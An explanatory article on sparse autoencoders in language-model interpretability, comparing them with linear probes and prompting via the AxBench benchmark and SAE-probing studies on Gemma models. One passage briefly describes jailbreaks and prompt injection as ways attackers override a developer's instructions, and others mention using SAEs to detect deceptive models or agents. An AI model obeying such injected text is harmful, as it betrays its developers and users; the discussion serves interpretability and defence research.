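# Sparse autoencoders against linear probes and prompting, and the DeepMind team that scaled back its work on them

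## What sparse autoencoders and linear probes are, and what was hoped of SAEs by 2024

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks that researchers use to analyze the internal workings of large language models. An SAE splits the numbers inside a model into many units, and people can often describe what a unit responds to in a few words, such as "text in Arabic script". By 2024 SAEs had become the leading tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. In early 2025 three studies compared SAEs with simpler methods. Linear probes, which are ordinary classifiers, were better at detecting concepts, and written instructions were better at changing what a model produces. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published one of these studies in March 2025 and announced that it was lowering the priority of fundamental SAE research.

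### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. An activation is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer takes as input and adds to.

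The individual entries rarely mean much to a person. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore look for meaning in directions in the space of activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as "written in French" corresponds to a direction in this space, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) notes that the hypothesis has critics. Both SAEs and linear probes still rely on some version of it.

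A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and a model trained on much of the internet presumably needs to represent more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the model represents the extra concepts by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that very small networks do this, and that the directions form triangles, pentagons and other regular figures. The paper also warned that it was unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

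Packing concepts together causes interference. When two directions overlap, a readout along one also picks up the other, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Packing works only if few concepts are present at once.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to run the weighted sum backwards, from the activations alone to the directions and their amounts. Nobody supplies labels. Researchers run a language model over billions of tokens, store the activations at one layer, and train a network with a single hidden layer to rebuild each activation from a few active units. In simplified notation, the two halves of the SAEs that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained are:

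encoder: f = σ(Ex + b)

decoder: x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers, and f is a much longer list of M non-negative numbers. Each entry of f is a latent. Column i of the matrix D is the direction dᵢ for latent i, so the decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Lieberum and colleagues called the units that an SAE learns "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that the language model may represent. Earlier papers had called both "features".

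The function σ determines which latents fire. In the first SAEs it was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with ReLU. When a concept is absent, the encoder's raw score for it is usually low but not always negative, so the latent sometimes fires when it should not. Lowering the constant b prevents this, but it also lowers the score by the same amount when the concept is present. The paper's replacement, JumpReLU, has a separate threshold θ for each latent. It sets scores below θ to zero and leaves scores above θ unchanged.

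Training adjusts the matrices, the constants and the thresholds to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² measures how badly the SAE has rebuilt the activation, ‖f‖₀ counts the latents that fired, and λ is the amount each one adds to the loss. The average count over many tokens is the SAE's L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Older SAEs instead had an L1 penalty, on the sum of the latents' values. An L1 penalty is easier to train with, but it penalizes the size of the values as well as the number of latents that fire, so the values come out too small. With either penalty, for a given method and number of latents, making an SAE sparser typically makes it rebuild activations less faithfully.

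An SAE's training loss does not refer to meaning, so its latents come without names. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) named them by auto-interpretation, a procedure that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description. It then uses only the description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other passages, and the latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five latents in one of their SAEs, GPT-4 described one as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", which scored 0.55. Another became "legal terms and court case references" and scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than no description. In a 2024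 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team judged the technique useful but warned that it may introduce systematic biases.

Work on SAEs grew quickly. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues published work on SAEs for two small open models. Bricken and colleagues followed in October with a one-layer model, splitting its 512 neurons into 4,096 latents in their main run. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, and training them took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Most of the tests in the following sections use these SAEs.

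### A worked example in the plane

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are represented by arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart. The dot product, which measures how far two arrows point the same way, is −0.5 for any two of them. The three arrows add up to zero, so different mixtures can land on the same point, as a dark red and a salmon pink do. Sparsity removes this ambiguity, because if at most two of the colours may be present at once, each point represents only one mixture.

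A simple encoder can still get the strengths of the concepts wrong. Suppose two concepts are present at full strength, so the activation is x = d₁ + d₂, and the encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction. The result is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for d₁, also 0.5 for d₂, and −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 for d₃, which ReLU turns into 0. The right two latents fire, but at half strength, so the decoder returns 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂, which is half the original vector. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case, but when d₁ is present alone, its latent would then be 2 instead of 1.

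In a real model, interference can be positive or negative, and a threshold is meant to prevent false activations. If the toy encoder has a threshold of 0.6, the latent for d₁ still fires at full strength when d₁ is present alone. On d₁ + d₂, however, both scores are only 0.5, so no latent fires and the decoder returns zero. The loss is then the squared length of x, which is 1. If both latents fired at 0.5, the loss would be 0.25 + 2λ, so training favours no latents firing when λ exceeds 0.375.

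The same plane shows why accurate reconstruction is not enough either. An encoder that sets each latent to ⅔(dᵢ·x + 1) reconstructs x perfectly whenever at most two directions are present, each at full strength. But when only d₁ is present, it turns on all three latents, at 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the readings are no use for telling which concept is present.

Someone who knew the three directions could try every pair and find the right one. That search is infeasible in a large model because solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues also preferred a simple encoder because a more sophisticated method might recover concepts from the activations that the model itself cannot extract. People who worked with SAEs knew that a simple encoder had drawbacks. In a 2024 update, Google DeepMind called the encoder "a weak function with a range of issues".

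### Linear probes and steering

To build a linear probe, a researcher chooses a concept and collects examples with and without it, such as harmful and harmless requests. She runs the model on them and trains a linear classifier on the activations. The probe's score is w·x + b, where x is the activation and w has one weight for each entry of x. Researchers also call it a dense probe because it can use all the entries. The difference-in-means method requires even less computation. It subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, and uses the result as the direction w.

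In the plane, seven activations have at most two directions at full strength. A probe for d₁ that uses w = d₁ scores them as follows.

| Activation | Score (dot product with d₁) | Is d₁ present? |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 1 | yes |
| d₁ + d₂ | 0.5 | yes |
| d₁ + d₃ | 0.5 | yes |
| none | 0 | no |
| d₂ | −0.5 | no |
| d₃ | −0.5 | no |
| d₂ + d₃ | −1 | no |

Any cut-off between 0 and 0.5 sorts all seven correctly. Difference in means finds the same direction without needing it as an input, because the two averages are ⅔d₁ and −½d₁, so their difference points along d₁.

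The usual measure of such a classifier is AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The probe ranks all twelve pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1.0. The SAE latent for d₁, with its threshold of 0.6, fires on only one of the three positive cases, so its AUROC is 0.67 if ties count as half. Without the threshold, its AUROC would also be 1.0, even though it rebuilds d₁ + d₂ at half strength. Poor reconstruction and poor detection can therefore occur separately.

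A k-sparse SAE probe is a classifier that uses only k latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compute each latent's average over the positive and the negative training examples and keep the k latents whose averages differ most. They then train an ordinary classifier on those k numbers. With k = 1, the probe uses a single latent. A larger k helps only if the latents still contain the information the classifier needs. In the plane with the threshold at 0.6, all three latents are zero on d₁ + d₂, on d₂ + d₃ and on the empty activation, so no classifier trained on the latents can distinguish these three inputs, for any k. Experiments are needed to measure how often a trained SAE loses a concept in this way.

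Each row of an SAE's encoder is a set of weights on the activation, like a linear probe, so Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as a large set of linear probes without known labels. A probe learns its weights from examples of the concept it will detect, whereas an SAE learns them by reconstructing activations in general from a few active features. A probe should therefore do better on data like its training set. Shi and colleagues stress that a good probe result shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it.

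Evidence that a model uses a direction has to come from intervention. To steer a model, a researcher changes its activations while it runs, most simply by adding αv, a chosen multiple of a direction v. The direction can come from difference in means or from an SAE's decoder. With an SAE, she can also clamp a latent at a fixed value α. In Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure, the SAE first encodes the activation x, and the researcher records the reconstruction error x − x̂. She then sets latent i to α, decodes, and adds the error back to preserve what the SAE failed to capture. The result is x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ, so clamping adds the latent's direction dᵢ in an amount that depends on fᵢ, how active the latent already was on that token.

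Another way to change a model's output is to ask for the change in the prompt, which requires no access to its activations. Prompting is a baseline for any steering method, meaning a simpler or standard method that a new one must at least match.

### Three hopes

Researchers wanted several things from SAEs, and an SAE could deliver one without the others.

The most ambitious hope was that SAEs would completely decompose a model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that activations are sparse sums of unknown "ground truth" directions, and they aimed for a dictionary with a close match for every one. Bricken and colleagues saw no way to search or enumerate what goes on inside a large model without such a decomposition, because the space of possible activations grows exponentially with the model's size. With a complete dictionary, one could in principle go through everything a model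 represents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who wrote up the DeepMind team's study in March 2025, described this as the hope that latents capture a canonical set of true concepts, but they doubted that such a set exists.

Crispness is a more modest goal than completeness. It requires each latent to match one human concept, whether or not the list is complete. The best early evidence is a latent that Bricken and colleagues found for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. When they held the latent at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, the output changed in keeping with that label. But the latent did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another latent fired instead. Bricken and colleagues also say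 that they picked their examples for ease of analysis. If enough latents were this clean, people could monitor a model for particular concepts and change its behaviour in predictable ways. The applications Lieberum and colleagues had in view included fixing hallucinations and preventing deception by autonomous agents.

Another hope was that SAEs would discover concepts nobody had thought to look for, such as the cause of a puzzling failure. A probe can only look for a concept that somebody has already named and collected examples of, but an SAE needs no labels. Discovery doesn't require a complete dictionary, and many latents can be muddled as long as some of the others are informative. Of the three hopes, this is the hardest to test against a probe, because an experiment that starts by choosing a concept doesn't test discovery.

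### Why researchers turned to downstream tasks

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so nobody can check whether an SAE has recovered them. In 2024 Google DeepMind's team tried training SAEs on two kinds of artificial model whose contents are known, but ran into difficulties with one kind and found the other too simple to stand in for a language model. Bricken and colleagues had earlier looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working. They tried a measure of total information, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They relied instead on inspection by eye, the share of tokens on which latents fire, the reconstruction error and small test cases.

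As the field moved to larger models, reconstruction and sparsity became the standard measures of an SAE's quality. Lieberum and colleagues plot L0 against two measures of fidelity: the fraction of the activations' variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, and how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. They treat the second as the main measure. Both take little compute and allow quick comparison between designs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU on the ground that it reconstructs activations at least as well as its rivals at the same sparsity, and added interpretability ratings to check that interpretability had not fallen.

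All of these measures are proxies. A better reconstruction at the same L0 is a better solution to the training problem, but it is little evidence that the latents match anything in the model. Interpretability ratings are better evidence, but people may find a latent easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several of the usual evaluations. In August 2024, the Gemma Scope team wrote that there was "no consensus" on a reliable measure of SAE quality. Their list of open problems included whether SAEs find the "true" concepts and whether they improve performance on real-world tasks compared with fair baselines.

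Researchers can avoid the last of those problems by testing SAEs on downstream tasks, which can be stated and scored without mentioning interpretability. Examples include flagging harmful requests and making a model write about a given topic. Researchers can see which method does better without knowing the true concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if SAEs really advance the understanding of models, they should improve results on some real task of control or explanation that is hard to fake. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that if SAEs are ever to help with something as hard as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make something possible that was not possible before. An SAE that came close to a strong baseline while working in a clearly different way would also have encouraged them.

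There was reason to expect SAEs to do well at detection. A dense probe has thousands of weights and can fit accidental patterns in its training data, such as a difference in formatting between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a handful of latents, each tied to a recognisable concept, is less likely to do this. It should therefore perform better out of distribution (OOD), on test data that differ in kind from the training data, and also when examples are few or some labels are wrong. There was no comparable argument for using SAEs in steering, where the baseline was a plain-English prompt to a model trained to follow instructions.

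## January 2025: prompting beats SAE steering on the AxBench benchmark

Most of the early evidence for SAE steering came from studies of a few latents, with little comparison against prompting. One of the first successes appeared in April 2024, in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda built on an experiment in which other researchers had made GPT-2 XL, a small model not trained to follow instructions, produce angry text. Those researchers had subtracted the model's activations on "Calm" from its activations on "Anger", and added the difference while the model continued the words "I think you're". Conmy and Nanda put the "Anger" activations through an SAE with 131,072 latents. On the word's last token, the most active latent was one for anger, although it supplied only 16% of the total activation. At the same level of damage to the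 model's predictions on ordinary text, adding only this latent's direction produced angry words in more of the continuations than adding the whole difference did.

Their results for weddings were less encouraging. A vector they built from the latents they could interpret did much worse than the original steering vector. They did improve the original by removing two directions that the SAE linked to blank spaces and that were there only because the prompts were padded. Google DeepMind asked readers to treat such findings like an idea a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Neither experiment had a prompting baseline, and GPT-2 XL would have been a poor model for one.

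Anthropic had shown that turning up a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge made its model Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues examined 29 latents related to social bias and politics. They varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and gave the model two tests of bias and two of knowledge. Steering between −5 and 5 did little harm to accuracy on the knowledge tests, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. A latent labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall score on one bias test by about 3% without making the answers less accurate.

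Other latents had effects that their labels did not suggest. Moving "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. A latent for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the latent for immigration increased them by 3.9%. Durmus and colleagues had chosen the latents by the text that activates them, and they note that this text may not predict how a latent changes the output. In a limited preliminary test, they also found that prompting was about as effective and specific as steering with latents.

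Two studies from November 2024 dealt with the same difficulty. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) reported results similar to Anthropic's, whose steered model gave fewer biased answers but lost some performance. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) used the SAE to measure which latents a given steering vector changed in the text that followed. They then built vectors meant to raise the desired latent with few side effects, instead of adding latents' directions.

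### How AxBench works

In January 2025, a mostly Stanford-based group published *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025), a much larger comparison. It tested SAEs, prompting, fine-tuning and several other methods on the same concepts. The benchmark has a detection task, in which a method must recognise text that contains a concept, and a steering task, in which it must make a model include the concept in its answers.

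The concepts are automatic labels for Gemma Scope latents, taken from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE latents. GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini wrote most of these labels. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, which were layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Both models are versions that Google trained to follow instructions. Some concepts are specific, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment", while others are vague, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities".

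For each concept, Wu and colleagues made 144 training examples, each with an instruction and a response. In half of them, GPT-4o-mini wrote a response that incorporates the concept. The other half contain the Gemma model's normal responses to unrelated instructions. The examples cost less than a cent per concept.

The detection test uses about 72 further examples per concept, including hard negatives, passages that look relevant but lack the concept. To make one, GPT-4o-mini lists words related to the concept, finds an unrelated second meaning for one of them, and writes a response that uses the word in that sense. For baseball, a hard negative might mention bats that live in caves. The training data contain no hard negatives, so a method that has only learned to spot typical words will make mistakes on the test.

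Most of the methods score every token. Wu and colleagues describe taking the highest token score as the passage's score, although they mention an average instead in their results section. They then compute AUROC for each concept.

### The methods

Wu and colleagues tested SAEs in two ways. In the first, they used the latent whose label had supplied the concept. They computed the detection score from its encoder weights and added its decoder direction to steer the model. In the second, called SAE-A, they ignored the latents' labels and chose the latent with the highest AUROC on the 144 training examples, so that SAE-A used the same labelled data as the competing methods.

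Difference in means and the linear probe each learned one direction from the training examples, and Wu and colleagues used that direction for both tasks. They also introduced a method of their own, rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), which trains a single direction w to detect and steer at once. In simplified notation, with xᵢ as the activation on token i:

detection score: sᵢ = ReLU(w·xᵢ)

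edit during training: xᵢ → xᵢ + m·w

Here m is the average of the k highest detection scores in the passage. Training adjusts w so that the model, with this edit, assigns a higher probability to the responses in the training data. A penalty on all scores outside the top k makes w less likely to respond to every token. The edit is strong only where w produces high detection scores, so a direction that steers well but detects badly does poorly in training. After training, researchers steer with ReFT-r1 the same way as with difference in means, by adding a chosen multiple of w.

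Prompting worked differently in the two tasks. For detection, GPT-4o-mini read each passage and rated how far the concept was present, so this baseline did not use Gemma's activations. For steering, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept even where it seemed out of place, and Wu and colleagues put this prompt before the instruction. The steering task also had fine-tuning baselines, trained on the 72 responses that contain the concept. Among these, LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights, and LoReFT learns small edits to its activations.

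### Scoring a steered answer

For each concept, the model answered ten everyday instructions in up to 128 tokens. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each activation-steering method, chose the best one on five of the instructions, and reported the scores on the other five. They repeated the choice for every concept and method. GPT-4o-mini then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether the concept is present, whether the answer relates to the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

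score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. The scoring is strict because a steering method can easily do well on one question by doing badly on another. Weak steering leaves a good answer without the concept, while strong steering can fill the answer with relevant words that make no sense together. When Wu and colleagues tried a single combined rating, the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction.

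AxBench includes sample answers to an instruction to explain natural selection, steered toward the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". With a prompt, Gemma-2-9B compared nature to a master artist working on a sculpture. The judge gave this answer 1 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. With the SAE latent, the model began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and described evolution as a well-attended event. That answer got 1, 1 and 2, or 1.2 overall. A ReFT-r1 answer about a vibrant meadow got the same ratings as the SAE's, but at a lower strength ReFT-r1 left the concept out and scored 0.

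### The results

This table gives the averages over the two models and four layers. The win rate is the percentage of concepts on which a method scored higher than the plain SAE, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Win rate against the SAE | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 89.0% | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 82.5% | – |
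| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 50% by definition | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen on labelled data | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% | 0.940 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, for an answer with three ratings of 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one SAE-steered answer in six scored above zero. No answer can score above 2, so prompting's average means that at least 45% of the prompted answers scored above zero. SAE steering mostly failed on this test, even with a separately chosen strength for each concept. Difference in means also failed most of the time, and it beat the SAE by much less than prompting did. The win rates probably include many ties because so many answers scored zero, and ties pull the rates towards 50%.

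Prompting also worked better on a larger model, while SAE steering did not. From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, the average score for prompting rose from 0.71 to 1.07, while the score for SAE steering stayed at about 0.16. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on layer 10 of the smaller model, with 0.633 against 0.698, but fell far behind on the larger one. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a bigger model from the same family is usually better at following instructions, which should help prompting and has no obvious benefit for SAE steering.

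How the latent was applied does not explain the SAE's low score. When Wu and colleagues clamped the latent instead of adding its direction, the average fell to 0.088. Clamping scored higher on the larger model, but still lower than addition.

In detection, difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The SAE's result depended heavily on how Wu and colleagues chose the latent. A latent chosen by its label had an AUROC of 0.695, and one chosen on the training examples had 0.917. The second method closed about nine-tenths of the gap with difference in means, leaving the SAE 0.025 behind. The SAEs evidently had latents that could recognise most of these concepts, but the latent with the matching description was often a different one.

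A high AUROC on this test is not very impressive, though, because a classifier that only counts words, without access to any activations, reached 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, and language models asked to write about a concept tend to use telltale words. Even with hard negatives, the benchmark does little to distinguish the good detectors from each other.

The plain SAE did even worse when the concept was rare, as most concepts are in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, reducing the share of positives to about 1%, and measured F1, a score that falls with both false alarms and misses. On layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, F1 dropped from 0.918 to 0.711 for difference in means and from 0.765 to 0.281 for the SAE. The SAE's drop may be surprising, since a sparse latent is supposed to stay inactive on irrelevant text.

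### Why good detectors can steer badly

The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, scoring 0.098 against 0.165. Difference in means detected concepts about as well as the probe but scored more than twice as high in steering. One likely reason is that the best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the direction in which activations shift when the concept is present.

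For example, suppose an activation has two entries. The concept adds 1 to the first entry, and an unrelated disturbance adds the same random amount to both. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the disturbance and detects the concept perfectly. But adding (1, −1) to an activation also lowers the second entry, which the concept never affects. Difference in means, with enough examples, gives the direction (1, 0). This direction is the right one to add, although it detects the concept less reliably because the disturbance still affects the first entry. Jørgensen and Hansen make a similar point about SAEs. They argue that the encoder's weights may reflect more than the concept, so they take the decoder's direction as the better representation of it.

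Using the decoder does not guarantee good steering either. Choosing the latent by its AUROC on labelled data greatly improved detection, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. A latent can reliably indicate that a concept is present without having much influence on whether the model writes about it. Durmus and colleagues had similarly found that the text that activated a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet was a poor guide to its effects. The AxBench result also limits what better labels could achieve, because even an accurate label based on the text that activates a latent may be little help in predicting what the latent does to the output.

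### How far the labels are to blame

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from SAE labels to be fair to SAEs, since concepts from elsewhere might not have had matching latents. But a mistake in a label hurts only the SAE's results, because the other methods learn from examples that GPT-4o-mini wrote to fit the label, or receive the label itself in a prompt. If a latent labelled as positive sentiment actually responds to reports of successful events, steering with it will produce such reports. The SAE's answer about natural selection reads as though something like this had happened.

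The AxBench paper acknowledges that automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas, and that this at least partly explains the SAEs' poor performance. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had another handicap, because Google had trained them on the version of the model without instruction training. But the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B were trained on the instruction-trained version, and the plain SAE's detection scores were even lower on that model.

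The choice of concepts also affects how widely the result applies. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that concepts from SAE labels are often very narrow, and that AxBench does not group them by subject or level of detail. A good score on concepts such as rental equipment and mathematical roots would not show that a method can make a model more honest or more cautious. Another possible weakness is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples and the steering prompts and also graded the answers. It may have given too high a score to answers that mention a concept in the way its own prompts suggested.

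These objections make it hard to tell how much of the SAE's low score came from the latents and how much from the choice among them, but none shows that SAEs would have beaten prompting in a better test. Later researchers raised the score considerably by choosing latents differently, as in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025).

### Is prompting a fair baseline?

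Google trained these Gemma models to follow prompts but didn't train them to respond sensibly to vectors added to their activations. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore say the prompting baseline "can seem unfair", though they agree that the comparison matters for most practical uses.

Whether it is fair to compare SAE steering with prompting depends on what the experiment is for. Someone who wants a chatbot to mention baseball has no reason to ignore the model's training, and should use the method that works. The extra computation is not much of an argument against prompting either. In *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu (2025) estimates that for a typical model with 7 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token steering prompt adds about 0.06% to the computation. A steering vector adds even less, but both amounts are negligible. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, which tested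 SAE steering software from the interpretability company Goodfire on Llama models, also found plain instructions the best choice overall. Automatic steering made the text less coherent and still fell short on the target behaviour.

Prompting is a less relevant comparison for finding out whether SAEs have identified directions that the model uses, because a prompt can succeed through any mechanism in the model, whether or not a latent represents the concept well. Difference in means and ReFT-r1 are closer comparisons, because they also steer by adding a single direction. SAEs did worse than both, and ReFT-r1's result shows that one direction can steer far better than the SAE's did. But both methods, unlike the SAE, learned from labelled examples of each concept, and ReFT-r1 also trained directly on the kind of output that scores well on the test.

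### Where a prompt is no substitute

Prompting has weaknesses that AxBench was not designed to measure. An attacker can override the developer's instructions with text typed directly to the model (a jailbreak) or planted in a document it will read (a prompt injection). Zhengxuan Wu argues that steering may be safer when a developer needs to keep a concept out of the output. He cites RePS, a method for training a steering direction, which resisted jailbreaks that defeated prompts. This supports steering in general, but the direction did not come from an SAE. Wu and colleagues do cite a 2024 result that favours SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions in its code, and reported a better trade-off between control and performance than with the alternatives. AxBench only tests adding a concept, so its results do not carry over directly to suppression.

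Researchers can also use steering to check a latent's label. Jørgensen and Hansen do this by turning the latent up and seeing whether the output changes as expected from the label. Prompting cannot provide this check because a prompt doesn't isolate any particular latent.

AxBench also measures side effects only in a limited way. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that, apart from the target concept, the benchmark checks only whether an answer is fluent and follows the instruction. A latent that made the model more prejudiced about age, as one did in Anthropic's study, could pass both checks. A prompt with the same side effect could pass them too, and Anthropic's preliminary comparison gave no reason to think that prompts are more precise.

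Wu and colleagues also proposed a substitute for an SAE's list of latents that takes little compute to train. They used difference in means and ReFT-r1 to learn directions for about 16,000 concepts in each model, and released the results. Anyone can add a concept without retraining the rest. However, the concept descriptions came from the labels of SAE latents, and Wu and colleagues accept that the two approaches can complement each other.

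## February 2025: SAE probes against ordinary probes on 113 datasets

AxBench tested detection with a balanced set of labelled examples for every concept, which suits a dense probe. The case for SAE probes depended on harder conditions, where there are few examples, some labels are wrong, or the test text differs from the training text. Researchers had tried some of these conditions in late 2024, and their first results were encouraging.

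### Encouraging results in late 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team tried using SAE latents to tell harmful prompts about biology from harmless ones. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained one classifier on raw activations and another on latents, then compared the two on several sets of synthetic prompts and one set labelled "human". They used an 18-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained the SAEs on text with extra biology in it.

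A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activation. A classifier can use only the last token, or it can use max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. With max-pooling, the latents did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic prompts, or slightly better. On the "human" set, the last token worked better than max-pooling, and with Sonnet the raw activations did slightly better than the latents. Bricken and colleagues thought that max-pooling might have overfitted the synthetic prompts, since it gave the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt.

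The latents did best on a set of prompts in other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and in base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. Their AUROC there was 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. People had hoped for this kind of out-of-distribution advantage, but it came from a single dataset and the team gave no margin of error.

Latents also made it easier to see what the classifier had learned. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or the use of italics. These instructions happened to occur mostly in harmless prompts in the synthetic training data. The team found that such text could mislead both classifiers, so the one trained on raw activations had evidently learned the same correlation.

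Bricken and colleagues described the work as preliminary and recommended raw activations where accuracy matters most, because latents make the classifier more complicated. They also reported that a classifier trained only on the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to capture, did about as well as one trained on the latents. They did not pursue this result, but suggested that the L1 penalty causes it by making the latents' values too small, which leaves some of each concept in the error.

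Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels then tried the idea on more than 60 datasets, in a two-week project supervised by Neel Nanda. They called their write-up "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" Across all combinations of dataset and training-set size, SAE probes beat the best of five baselines 27% of the time. With fewer than 34 training examples, they won 35% of the time, and both their wins and their losses were larger.

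SAE probes looked better when some training labels were wrong. Kantamneni and Engels flipped a share of the training labels at random and compared the SAE probe with logistic regression, the standard linear probe. With 30% of the labels flipped, the SAE probe won on more than 40% of the datasets, and with more flipped it won on over 60%. They attributed this to the SAE probe being restricted to a few meaningful latents, which gives it fewer ways to fit the wrong labels. For example, a grammar probe can rely on a latent that responds to ungrammatical sentences, and there may be no other latents that match the wrong labels. They found no advantage for SAE probes when one class was rare or when the test data differed from the training data. Even so, they concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

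### How the full study worked

About three months later, in February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues released the full study, and they no longer held that view. The study appeared that July at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They had expanded the collection to 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text. Some of the questions are easy, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room" or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Others would be hard for a person too, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The team deliberately included difficult tasks to avoid testing only those where a probe was likely to succeed.

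Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs. The team ran the model on each text, which could be anything from 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and stored the activation of the last token at layer 20. They trained five kinds of baseline classifier on it:

- logistic regression on the whole activation;
- logistic regression on at most 100 principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most;
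- k-nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the training examples closest to it;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network.

Each method had ten possible settings, and the team chose among them using validation data, which are examples held back from training. Logistic regression had the highest test score most often, although some of the other methods can fit much more complicated patterns.

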